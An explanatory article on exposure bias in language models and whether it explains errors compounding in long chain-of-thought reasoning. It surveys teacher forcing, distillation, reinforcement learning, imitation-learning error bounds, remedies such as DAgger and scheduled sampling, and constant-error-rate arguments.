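# Exposure Bias and the Compounding of Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning

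## How models are trained on other people's text and run on their own

Exposure bias is a mismatch between how a language model is trained and how it is used. During training, the model predicts the next token of text that someone else wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. The term also covers the further errors that may follow, because a model trained only to continue correct text may do badly after it makes a mistake. Researchers proposed the idea in 2015, when language models wrote captions and translated sentences. It is now a common explanation for failures in long chains of reasoning, where a model may write tens of thousands of words before it answers. Researchers dispute this explanation, and it fits newer models less clearly because part of their training consists of continuing their own text.

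### One token at a time

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) describes this procedure as a loop that starts from a special opening symbol. The model takes the text so far, called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, or takes the most likely one, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The loop never deletes a token, so after a mistake the model can only add more text.

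Training works on the same probabilities but with a different prefix. The developer takes a reference text with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, gives the model the first $t-1$ of them, and records how much probability the model puts on the true next token $w_t$. Training then adjusts the model to make this sum over all positions as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

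Here $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for the token on the left of the bar, given the prefix on the right. Both come from the reference text. This is teacher forcing. When the model writes, the prefix consists of tokens it has produced earlier, which a hat distinguishes from the reference:

$$\hat{w}_t \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \hat{w}_1, \dots, \hat{w}_{t-1})$$

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer. In one of its problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A correct chain, or trace, has the two steps "23 − 20 = 3" and "3 + 6 = 9".

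Suppose that after "23 − 20 =" the model gives "3" a probability of 0.9 and "4" a probability of 0.05. Teacher forcing adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss and moves on to the next position with "23 − 20 = 3" as the prefix. It would use the same prefix even if the model had strongly favoured "4", so the loss doesn't depend on what the model would do after "23 − 20 = 4".

When the model runs on its own, one trace in twenty contains that "4", and the model has to continue from it. It may write "4 + 6 = 10", which is correct arithmetic but gives the wrong answer because the 4 is wrong. It may make a new mistake and write "4 + 6 = 11". Or it may recover by going back, noting that 23 − 20 is 3, and reaching 9. Small slips like this are common. When Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which Google's LaMDA model had reached a wrong answer, they judged 46% to be almost correct, with only a minor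 fault such as a calculation error or a missing step.

### Whose text the model continues

Developers first train a model by teacher forcing on a very large body of general text. They then teach it to reason with a mix of supervised fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning. For exposure bias, the important difference between these methods is whether the prefix comes from the model being trained or from another source.

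Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also uses teacher forcing, on example solutions written by people or by another model. In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. The Thinking Machines Lab article *On-Policy Distillation* calls training off-policy when the student imitates outputs from an external source, and on-policy when the student trains on its own samples. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action, which here is the next token.) Off-policy distillation amounts to SFT on the teacher's traces. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the trace and the teacher grades each token, with a penalty equal to the log of the student's probability for that token minus the log of the teacher's.

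If the student has written "23 − 20 = 4. 4 + 6 = 10", the heavy penalty falls on the first "4". The "10" receives little penalty because any competent model would give it a high probability after "4 + 6 =". Thinking Machines Lab observed the same pattern in a real trace about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student had treated the question as pure arithmetic, and the penalties fell on the tokens that began this wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer was not penalized.

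Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no teacher. The model writes its own traces and a program checks the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out an influential version. For each question the model writes 16 traces, and a rule-based checker rewards the ones with a correct final answer in the required format. The training procedure then converts each reward $r_i$ into a score relative to the other traces in its group:

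$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 traces are right and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Each score applies to the whole trace, so a trace that contains "23 − 20 = 4", then a correction, and ends at 9 gets as much credit as one with no errors. This kind of training can therefore reward recovery, but it doesn't show where a failed trace went wrong.

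| Method | Who writes the prefix | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A person or another model | Every token of the example |
| Off-policy distillation | The teacher model | Every token of the teacher's trace |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | The teacher's grade for every token |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The model itself | One score for the whole trace |

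Reasoning models, which learn to write a long trace before answering, are trained in different ways. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone after general pre-training, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The better-known R1 was first fine-tuned on thousands of example traces, then trained by reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned again on data that included selected model outputs, and finally given more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also released smaller models distilled from R1. More recently, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have all adopted on-policy distillation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). Two reasoning models may produce similar-looking traces even though one was trained on its own text and the other only on its teacher's.

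### Where the idea came from

The term "teacher forcing" dates back to *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989), a paper about networks that carry an internal state from one moment to the next. The practice was already common at the time. It has a sound statistical basis. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so making the reference text as probable as possible requires using reference prefixes.

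Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (June 2015) explained in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an early mistake becomes part of the model's input and may put the model in a state it never encountered in training, which leads to further mistakes. They proposed replacing some of the reference tokens in training with tokens the model generated. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (November 2015) named the problem exposure bias because the model is exposed only to the data during training, never to its own predictions. They proposed a remedy based on reinforcement learning.

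Earlier work on exposure bias considered sentences of about 10 to 30 words. R1-Zero's training eventually allowed 65,536 tokens, roughly two thousand times as many. If errors compound, the effect should be much clearer in a trace of that length than in a caption. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that once a reasoning trace drifts, a model trained by teacher forcing fails to recognise the error and builds on it.

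The early papers showed that models trained with a remedy for exposure bias scored better, but they did not show that the remedy worked by reducing exposure bias. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that, in their parsing experiments, they could not tell whether their method had reduced the mismatch between training and generation or had only stopped the model from memorising a small training set. Schmidt argued more generally that no one had separated exposure bias from ordinary performance on unseen text.

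### What exposure bias has to show

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, split the claim into two testable parts: that the mismatch in prefixes hurts the output, and that the damage grows as the text goes on. For reasoning traces, it also helps to isolate the cause. Exposure bias explains the failure of long traces only if four things are true.

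1. The per-step error rate, meaning the probability that a given step is wrong, rises along the trace. A fall in the share of fully correct traces is not enough, because longer traces offer more chances to fail even at a constant rate. The way of counting matters too. A checker that marks "4 + 6 = 10" wrong because the reference has 9 will find a rising rate through inheritance alone, so the test has to judge each step by what the model had in front of it.

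2. The model's own output causes the rise, and length alone does not. Late steps come after more text and may be harder in themselves. He and colleagues dealt with this by comparing prefixes of equal length, some from real text and some from the model. A weaker kind of evidence appears in *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), which found that a student's next-token predictions in its own text and in its teacher's text grew further apart as the trace lengthened. The teacher's predictions diverged across the two texts as well, which the paper treats as a second, reversed exposure bias. But two texts that drift apart should draw different predictions from any model, and a different prediction need not be a worse one.

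3. The harm comes from the absence of such prefixes in training. A false "4" misleads any reader who trusts it, however well prepared, so some harm would remain with perfect training. Schmidt argues that exposure bias is at bottom a failure to generalise, since a model with enough capacity could match its training text exactly under teacher forcing and would then have no mismatch to suffer from. Nor are mistakes always absent from the reference text. R1-Zero's traces include passages where the model breaks off with "Wait" and starts a calculation again, and a student that learns from traces of this sort continues flawed prefixes regularly. The flaws in them are the teacher's, though, and the student may make others.

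4. The harm shrinks when training includes such prefixes. A higher final score after on-policy training does not settle this, because a change of method often changes the feedback as well as the prefix. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) points to a cleaner comparison: on-policy distillation differs from its teacher-forced counterpart in which prefixes receive the teacher's supervision. The outcome of that comparison is not a foregone conclusion. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that well-tuned off-policy methods matched on-policy distillation when several expert models passed their skills to one student.

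Four explanations of why long traces fail differ over which of these conditions they assume. The first assumes all of them. In this explanation, teacher forcing leaves a model unprepared for its own mistakes, so each mistake makes the next more likely. The second assumes none of them, because a small, constant error rate is enough to ruin a trace with many steps. The third, held by sceptics about exposure bias, is that ordinary training does not amplify errors, since models continue a flawed prefix nearly as well as a clean one. The fourth is that models handle long contexts poorly, whoever wrote them, and that next-token training never taught them the plans they need.

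## The case that exposure bias makes reasoning errors compound

According to the exposure bias explanation, long traces fail because one mistake leads to another. After a line such as "23 − 20 = 4", the model is continuing text unlike its training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which moves the prefix even further from that data. If this is right, a model can have a very low error rate on reference text and still fail most long problems.

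The theoretical support for this case comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, showed that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning applied to text. The prefix is the situation, the next token is the action, and the writer of the reference text is the expert. Results about behaviour cloning in tasks such as driving therefore also apply to language models.

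### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the expected number of wrong steps under behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $e$ the probability of a wrong step when all earlier steps are correct. Teacher forcing trains a model to reduce $e$.

Until its first mistake, the learner stays on the expert's path, where its chance of going wrong is $e$ per step. The chance that it has strayed by step $t$ is therefore at most $te$. Once off the path, it meets situations that the training data doesn't cover. Good performance in training guarantees nothing there, so the derivation assumes the worst, which is that the learner gets every later step wrong. The expected cost of step $t$ is then at most $te$, and the total over the task is at most

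$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} te = \frac{eT(T+1)}{2} \approx \frac{eT^2}{2}$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a looser form of the result, in which the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most $eT^2$.

Suppose that $e$ is 0.001 and the task has 100 steps. If each mistake cost only its own step, the learner would lose 0.1 steps on average. In the worst case it loses about 5. The gap widens quickly with length:

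| Steps in the task | Lost steps if each mistake costs one step | Lost steps if nothing after the first mistake is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

(The last figure is below the 500 that $eT^2/2$ would give, because $te$ overstates the chance of having strayed once that chance is large.)

The bound is a ceiling, and most tasks may stay well below it. But Ross and colleagues point out that some tasks do show quadratic growth. They cite a 2006 example by Matti Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time and the expected number of mistakes is

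$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac{1}{2}$$

With the same $e$ and $T$, this comes to about 4.7. The formula fits the task of repeatedly copying a single binary digit when each copy flips it with probability $e$. After one flip, every later digit is wrong until a second flip restores the original value. The number of wrong digits grows almost with the square of the length, even though the chance of a copying error is the same at every step and after every prefix.

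The quadratic growth in errors in the copying task comes entirely from inheritance, like the "10" in "4 + 6 = 10". It involves no error amplification, which is a rise in the per-step error rate caused by the model's own earlier output. So even if mistakes in reasoning traces grow quadratically when measured against a reference solution, that would not show that a model reasons worse after a mistake. The bound also doesn't establish how likely the worst case is, and later theory gives milder guarantees for models trained with the logarithmic loss that language models use.

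Ross and colleagues also showed when the extra cost stays proportional to length. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A learner with error rate $e$ *in the situations it reaches itself* has an extra cost of at most $ueT$. A driver who has drifted towards the verge can steer back within a second or two, so $u$ is small. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again.

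Reasoning traces are fairly forgiving by this standard, because a competent person who took over after "23 − 20 = 4" could write "wait, that should be 3" and lose only a line. But the guarantee also requires $e$, the error rate on the model's own prefixes, to be low, whereas teacher forcing lowers the error rate on reference prefixes.

### Remedies that put the learner's mistakes into training

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

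1. The expert performs the task, and the first learner trains on the record.
2. The learner performs the task. For every situation it reaches, the expert states what the right action would have been.
3. The developer adds these situations and actions to all the earlier data and trains a new learner on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the version that performs best in validation.

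After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one version meets the $ueT$ guarantee, apart from a small constant. Here $e$ now means the lowest error rate that any available learner could reach on the collected situations.

The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from a small image of the screen. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no examples of getting back to the middle of the track. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each of which added one lap of about 1,000 data points, the kart never fell off.

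The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the state of the game. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of a player pressed against one. The cloned player often ended up in that position and stayed there. These two games are the clearest demonstrations of exposure bias in the early literature, because data from situations the learner had reached itself improved its play when more expert data did not.

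DAgger needs an expert who can say what to do after any mistake. For text in 2015, that would have meant paying people to continue large numbers of flawed sentences, a job that on-policy distillation now gives to a teacher model. Scheduled sampling, the method of Bengio and colleagues, needs no expert. At each position in a reference sentence, the model receives at random either the true previous token or one it has just generated. Its target is still the next token of the reference. True tokens are more likely early in training and generated ones later, so the model moves gradually from clean prefixes to its own.

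Keeping the reference as the target causes a problem, which Ferenc Huszár described in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* (2015). Suppose half the reference solutions to the cafeteria problem subtract first ("23 − 20 = 3", then "3 + 6 = 9") and half add first ("23 + 6 = 29", then "29 − 20 = 9"). For simplicity, treat each line as one token. Late in training, the first line comes from the model and the target for the second comes from whichever reference solution the program picked, so the two are unrelated. After the model writes "23 − 20 = 3", its target is "29 − 20 = 9" half the time. Its best strategy is to give each second line a probability of one half, whatever it wrote first, and half its solutions then make no sense.

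Huszár argued that the scheduled sampling objective is inconsistent because, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the model with the lowest loss isn't the one that reproduces the training text. This matters less when a problem has only one correct solution, since the reference line is then right whatever the model has just written. But the model would still learn to write "3 + 6 = 9" directly after "23 − 20 = 4", without correcting the error.

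*Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) later compared scheduled sampling with plain teacher forcing on news sentences of about 27 words, scoring the output by how many short word sequences it shared with real text. Scheduled sampling scored 12.1 and teacher forcing 15.4. On a second dataset, the scores were 6.2 and 9.6. The models were small recurrent networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that scheduled sampling could make the output worse.

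MIXER, a method from Ranzato and colleagues, gradually replaces the fixed target with a score for the whole sentence. Training starts with ordinary teacher forcing. In the next stage, the model still receives the reference for most of each sentence but writes the last few tokens itself. A metric such as BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference, scores the finished sentence. A reinforcement learning rule called REINFORCE then makes the tokens of high-scoring sentences more likely and those of low-scoring sentences less likely. The part the model writes grows by a few tokens at a time until it covers the whole sentence. The slow start is necessary because a model that picks at random from thousands of words almost never writes a sentence that scores well.

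MIXER trains a model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, which resembles how developers train many reasoning models today. Its better scores are ambiguous evidence for exposure bias, because Ranzato's group directly optimised the score used at test time, as Xu and colleagues note.

### Measuring accumulated error

None of the work on these remedies measured exposure bias itself. Xu and colleagues tried to measure it by having models complete sentences from their openings. Quality fell as the opening got longer, and it fell faster when the sentence was new to the model. They took this as a sign of exposure bias. But people had written both the familiar and the new openings, so the test shows how well the models handled unfamiliar human text rather than text they had generated themselves.

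Arora and colleagues came closer by turning the imitation-learning bound into a measurement. They needed an expert to compare the model with at every position, including positions in text that no person wrote, and used a second language model, which they call the oracle. The error at a position is the average of $\log(o/p)$ over the oracle's possible next tokens, where $o$ is the oracle's probability for the token and $p$ is the model's. It is zero when the two agree. Let $\epsilon_l$ be the average error over the first $l$ positions of human text, and $R(l)$ the total error over the first $l$ positions of text the model wrote. Then

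$$\text{AccErr}(l) = \frac{R(l)}{\epsilon_l}, \qquad \%\text{ExAccErr}(l) = 100 \times \frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon_l}{l\,\epsilon_l}$$

The first quantity is the accumulated error divided by the average error on human text. It would equal $l$ if the model did equally well on human-written and self-written prefixes, and $l^2$ in the worst case. The second is the percentage increase in error with self-written prefixes.

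The model under test was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, released by OpenAI in 2019. The oracle was a GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia articles. The researchers cut a collection of Wikipedia articles into passages of 512 tokens. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage, 20,000 times in all, and had it continue to at most 512 tokens. Accumulated error grew faster than length, on a curve they describe as near-quadratic, and the excess percentage rose almost in a straight line. The size of the excess depended on how the program chose each token:

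| Way of choosing the next token | Excess error | Share of repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search (keeps the five best partial texts) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling with the probabilities flattened slightly | 25% | 0.16 |

The repeated share was 0.03 in human text. When the program always chose the most likely token, one continuation about a naval blockade repeated the same sentence to the end.

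Perplexity, the standard score for language models, did not reflect any of this. It is the exponential of the average loss per token on held-out human text, so every prefix is correct. Arora and colleagues found that the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with $\epsilon_l$ but only 0.40 with the error per token on text the model wrote itself. The first correlation is close to true by definition. A developer who tracks only perplexity could therefore overlook a serious problem in generation.

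The measured effect is much smaller than "near-quadratic" suggests. With an excess of 70% after 512 tokens, the accumulated error is about 870 times the average error per token. It would be 512 times without accumulation and about 262,000 times in the worst case. The curve bends upwards but stays very close to the bottom of that range.

Two features of the experiment also make the cause uncertain. The oracle was also trained by teacher forcing, so its estimates for strange, repetitive text may be poor. And the results in the table don't fit a simple account in which each slip leads to more. Flattening the probabilities makes unlikely tokens more common, which ought to produce more slips, but it gave the least excess error. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness keeps the model out of loops, so its prefixes stay closer to human text. If that is right, much of the excess in the first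 two rows comes from always choosing likely tokens, which a user can change without retraining the model.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, repeated the measurement on more recent models that answer questions about images. They distilled teachers of 7 to 8 billion parameters into students of 2 billion or fewer. Using the teacher as the oracle is an improvement because the student's task is to match it. On 1,000 examples with answers longer than 100 tokens, they summed the difference between student and teacher token by token, once with reference prefixes and once with prefixes the student had written. The second total rose steadily further above the first.

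A widening gap between two running totals is weak evidence of compounding, because the gap would also widen, in a straight line, if every token were worse by the same small amount. The excess percentage is more informative. It rose quickly to about 30% and then levelled off, so a student's own prefixes made its predictions worse, but the effect per token stopped growing early in the answer. The total therefore grew linearly at a higher rate, whereas in GPT-2 the excess was still rising.

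Chen and colleagues then trained the student to take one step off the reference path. At each position they sampled four tokens from the student and trained it to match the teacher's prediction of what follows each one. The excess fell to between −10% and 10%. This supports the third and fourth conditions for exposure bias, because a small amount of practice on the student's own tokens removed most of the measured harm. However, the student's average score on six benchmarks rose only modestly, from 65.0 to 66.4. Several of these benchmarks require only a short answer or a choice between options, which leaves little room for errors to build up. The gain might be larger on traces of thousands of tokens.

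### Long traces and small models

The recent version of the argument about reasoning focuses on recovery from mistakes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* describes teacher forcing as a "comfort zone" in which the model never encounters the consequences of a mistake. The paper adds that example solutions imply that all the preceding steps are right. This may be the most persuasive part of the argument. If every line in the training text is true, a model that treats earlier lines as true will predict the text better than one that doesn't, so training will reinforce that behavior. The model therefore learns to rely on earlier lines, including any false ones it later writes itself.

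As a remedy, the paper proposes giving more weight in training to "recovery tokens", the ones that bring a flawed solution back on course. It supports all of this by argument and doesn't measure how often fine-tuned models fail to recover. Its premise describes polished textbook solutions well, but not DeepSeek-R1's traces, which include wrong turns and corrections.

The most striking experimental result comes from small models trained on such traces. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) studied nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all of which already answered mathematics questions with short chains of thought. They fine-tuned each model by teacher forcing on sets of 8,000 to 220,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, all of which reached the correct answer, and tested it on three sets of competition and school mathematics.

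After training on 8,000 traces, most of the models were worse than before. Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 50% to 45%. The answers also became much longer.

To explain the loss, Luo and colleagues suggest that a small model first picks up the surface habits of long reasoning, and that the extra length then gives errors more opportunity to accumulate. They have good evidence for the first stage. In the Qwen models, the share of answers containing re-checking rose from below 5% to about 75% after training on 8,000 traces, and in two of the models the answers with re-checking were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest.

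For the second stage, they built a test that needs no mathematical knowledge, consisting of 400 random arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations each. After training on the 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped by 30%, and its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600.

In one of their examples, the task was to compute (14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60, which is 11,440. The original Qwen2.5-3B got it right in a few lines. The version trained on 8,000 traces worked correctly as far as 11,250, then added 50 and wrote 11,290. This error left its total 10 short, at 11,430. It started again several times and made the same mistake each time. At one point it used a better method, adding 59, 71 and 60 first to get 190, but it then added 190 to 11,250 incorrectly. After more than 5,000 tokens, it settled on 11,430.

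The model made its first error when every line above it was correct, on a sum that the original model got right. At least in this trace, then, fine-tuning had damaged the model's arithmetic before there was any mistake to build on. A supporter of the exposure-bias view would point instead to the repetition, since the false line was in the prefix each time the model tried again.

### Too little data as a rival explanation

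Accuracy recovered as the training set grew. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original accuracy after 16,000 traces, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was slightly above its own after 32,000. A version of Qwen2.5-3B trained on 64,000 traces solved the long sum above and checked its steps as it worked. Answers also got shorter as accuracy improved.

Exposure bias doesn't easily explain this result. The larger sets came from the same teacher, and the models still learned from them through teacher forcing, so they never practiced continuing their own text during fine-tuning. If that lack of practice had caused the loss, most of the loss should have remained after training on 64,000 traces, just as extra laps of expert driving did not improve the kart's driving.

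The improvement cannot come from more training steps either. The models trained on 8,000 traces went through their data four times in batches of 8, which makes about 4,000 updates, while those trained on 64,000 traces made three passes in batches of 64, or about 3,000 updates. But the change in batch size complicates the comparison. Luo and colleagues kept the learning rate the same, so each update in the smallest runs was as large but rested on only eight traces. Noisy updates could have caused some of the damage, and a run with 8,000 traces and a larger batch would help to separate this effect from the shortage of data.

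A defender of the exposure bias explanation could reply that a model that has learned more from its teacher makes fewer mistakes, so it leaves the teacher's path less often. They could add that R1's traces contain errors and corrections, so a larger set provides more examples of recovery. Both points are plausible, and they explain why the kart and the language models responded so differently to more expert data. But they make exposure bias harder to distinguish from ordinary under-training, because the remedy for both is more of the same data.

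The exposure-bias view fits the smallest models better. After training on all 220,000 traces, Qwen2.5-0.5B was still at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B was at 15%, down from 24%. These models may be too small to reproduce R1's reasoning at all. Theorists call this misspecification, meaning that no model of the kind being trained can match the expert everywhere. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that such a learner is bound to make some mistakes and therefore needs to interact with its environment during training. The kart's linear controller was probably misspecified too. But a model too small to follow long reasoning would do badly even if someone corrected its prefix after every step.

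Luo and colleagues also trained some of the models with reinforcement learning, which let them practise on their own traces. Qwen2.5-0.5B, previously trained on 128,000 teacher-forced traces, quickly regained the accuracy it had lost and finished 13% above the original model's accuracy, as exposure bias would predict. But models first trained on 8,000 traces did not catch up with models that had not been trained on long traces. A lack of practice on their own text therefore can't fully explain their problems, although a model that is seldom right also gets few rewards to learn from.

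On this evidence, too little data accounts for most of the loss at 8,000 traces, and exposure bias may have added to it. A direct test would give the 8,000-trace model partial solutions, some correct and some containing its own mistakes, and compare how often the next step is wrong. If the error rate were high after both kinds, the model would have learned the task badly. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy, answer length and the share of answers with re-checking, none of which can distinguish poor learning from exposure bias.

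## The case that a small constant error rate is enough

Long traces could fail even if a model continued its own text as well as it continues text written by others. If each step has the same small chance of an error, and a single error makes the final answer wrong, the probability of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of steps.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put this argument forward in March 2023 in a debate at New York University, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* His version counts tokens. All the texts a model could write form a tree that branches at every token, and the correct answers form a much smaller tree inside it. Let $e$ be the probability that the next token leaves the smaller tree. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

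$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is almost never correct. In a Twitter thread after the debate, LeCun accepted that further training can reduce $e$, but argued that the exponential decay remains as long as the model is autoregressive. In the slides for his Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he describes the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He proposes instead a system that predicts the results of possible actions and searches for a sequence that meets its objective.

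This argument does not depend on how the model learned. It holds even if the error rate is the same on reference text and self-written text, and the same before and after a mistake. A pocket calculator that made an error once in every hundred operations would show the same decay, although it has no training data to depart from.

### How long a trace can get

The formula also gives the length at which success falls to a chosen level. Let $p = 1 - e$ be the chance that a step is right, and $s$ the success rate required. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives

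$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this under the assumptions that every step has the same independent chance of being right and that the model never corrects itself. Some values, rounded to the nearest step:

| Chance that a step is right | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 7 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 |
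| 99.9% | 105 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 1,054 | 6,931 |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of output a model can sustain. Razied, a commenter whose defence of LeCun appears in the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, objects that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat yet "merely" double the length of coherent text. But Sinha and colleagues stress the benefit. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains less than one point on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks ten times as long. Progress can therefore appear to be slowing on tests of short tasks while models are quickly becoming able to complete longer ones.

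Error rates per token and per step are not directly comparable. If a step takes 20 tokens, a 1% error rate per token means an 18% error rate per step. A trace that filled the 65,536 tokens allowed in R1-Zero's training would succeed half the time only if fatal errors occurred no more than about once per 95,000 tokens. Since reasoning models do solve problems with very long traces, either their rate of fatal errors is very low or they recover from many of their mistakes.

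### Problems with many steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the argument more carefully, counting steps and allowing for some recovery. They distinguished wide problems from deep ones. A wide problem consists of separate pieces that the solver combines at the end. In long multiplication, for example, the solver multiplies the first number by each digit of the second and then adds the results. If each of $n$ pieces fails independently with probability $e$, all of them are right with probability $(1-e)^n$. Several errors can cancel out and leave the right total, but this seldom happens.

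In a deep problem, each step works on the result of the step before. Let $s_n$ be the probability that the result is right after $n$ steps, and $c$ the probability that a step turns a wrong result into a right one. A result can be right because it was right before and the step went well, or because it was wrong and the step repaired it:

$$s_n = (1-e)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1})$$

Dziri and colleagues treat $c$ as the largest possible chance of repair, which makes the right-hand side an upper limit on $s_n$. If the chance is exactly $c$ at every step, $s_n$ settles where losses and repairs balance, so that $e\,s = c\,(1-s)$. This gives

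$$s = \frac{c}{c+e}$$

With an error rate of 1%, the outcome depends heavily on $c$:

| Chance of repair per step | Success after 100 steps | Success in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

Success approaches zero only if repair is much rarer than error. Dziri and colleagues think it usually is, because a step with a wrong input gives the right output only by luck, which is unlikely when the step has many possible outputs. This is reasonable for a step like "4 + 6", where the 4 should be a 3 and only a second slip could give the correct 9. It is much less reasonable for a model that can write "wait, 23 − 20 is 3". The paper also proves a more general version in which a trace is either valid or invalid at each step. That version covers deliberate corrections and gives the same limit, but the argument about luck is no longer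 a reason to expect $c$ to be small.

The paper's experiments used GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which all predate reasoning models. The researchers compared the values in the models' written working with those in a correct solution. Almost all the values in the first layers of a calculation were right, but the share of correct values fell sharply towards zero in later layers. Correct calculations from wrong inputs, like "4 + 6 = 10", usually outnumbered new mistakes from right inputs, like "23 − 20 = 4". A constant error rate would produce this pattern if later steps inherited earlier mistakes. But the paper has no category for a new mistake made from a wrong input, like "4 + 6 = 11", so its counts can't show whether one mistake makes another more likely.

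### Why the first error matters

The first error in a trace always follows a correct prefix, because any error in the prefix would have come earlier. So a model's ability to handle wrong prefixes has no effect on whether it makes a first error.

The same point in symbols is that, if $e_t$ is the chance of an error at step $t$ when all earlier steps are right, then

$$P(\text{no errors in } T \text{ steps}) = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_T)$$

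This product does not include error rates after a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) derives LeCun's formula this way, using only error rates on correct prefixes.

Suppose that two models each write traces of 100 steps. The first has an error rate of 1% throughout. The second also has an error rate of 1% until its first error, but 10% from then on, which is a severe case of error amplification. At step $t$, the second model is still free of errors with probability $0.99^{t-1}$, so its expected number of errors is

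$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left[0.01 \times 0.99^{t-1} + 0.10 \times (1-0.99^{t-1})\right] \approx 4.3$$

| | 1% throughout | 1%, then 10% after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flawless trace | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Expected errors per trace | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Average errors in a flawed trace | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Error rate at step 100, over all traces | 1% | 6.7% |

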